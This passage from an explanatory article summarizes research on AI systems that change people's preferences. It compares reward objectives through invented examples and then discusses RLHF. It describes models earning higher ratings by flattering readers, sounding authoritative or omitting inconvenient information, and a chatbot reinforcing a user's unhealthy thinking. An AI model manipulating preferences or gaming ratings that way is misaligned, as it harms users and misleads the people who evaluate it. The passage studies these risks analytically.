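| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Does the same to Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
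| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still push Derek into poetry, and doesn't aim for any improvement in preferences that the system could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait, and can't carry out useful long-term plans |
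| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to decide what is correct, and can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits nothing except inaction |

The initial-reward objective is unsafe even though the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please. In Derek's case, he initially wants to be a poet and would approve of the assistant's encouragement, but the system keeps acting on that wish after he no longer wants this. The rewards in such an example can be chosen to make the outcome arbitrarily bad for the later Derek.

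Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one step ahead leaves Bob alone, because its calculation includes the loss of 100 but none of the later gains. But the same system chooses clickbait, because its calculation leaves out the later loss of trust. A longer horizon fixes the clickbait problem but brings back the incentive to change Bob.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as well as having the system do nothing. Among these policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. But Bob's original self objects to any conspiracy theories, so the system must do nothing. It would also have to refuse the piano lessons, because the version of the child who hates the first lesson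 can veto them.

The comparison covers eight natural objectives and shows, with small invented examples, that each gives a bad or useless answer in some case. It doesn't prove that every possible objective fails. It assumes that the designers know every reward function and how preferences change, and that they can say what "doing nothing" means. A real system would have to learn the first two from behaviour, where preferences are hard to tell from mistakes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between being very cautious and judging which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people can, without a theory of how to do it, help friends whose wishes change.

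### Language models trained on human ratings

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. By then the answer may have affected their judgement. A model can therefore earn a better rating by being more helpful, but also by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information.

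They suggest that this may explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, which other researchers had already documented. The explanation is plausible, but sycophancy alone isn't evidence that models change people's preferences. If raters already like agreement, training on their ratings will produce agreeable models even if no rater changes their mind. To test whether the models' answers change preferences, researchers would have to measure what people thought before they read the answers, and compare them with similar people who had read something else.

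Training over whole conversations raises a different risk. Suppose a developer learns a reward model from what a therapy chatbot's user currently approves of, then trains the chatbot to score well on that model over many simulated conversations. This resembles the initial-reward objective. If the user currently endorses an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will learn to encourage it, even in conversations where the user might otherwise have begun to question it. Updating the reward model periodically may not help, because if the chatbot has kept the user thinking the same way, the user will give the same feedback.
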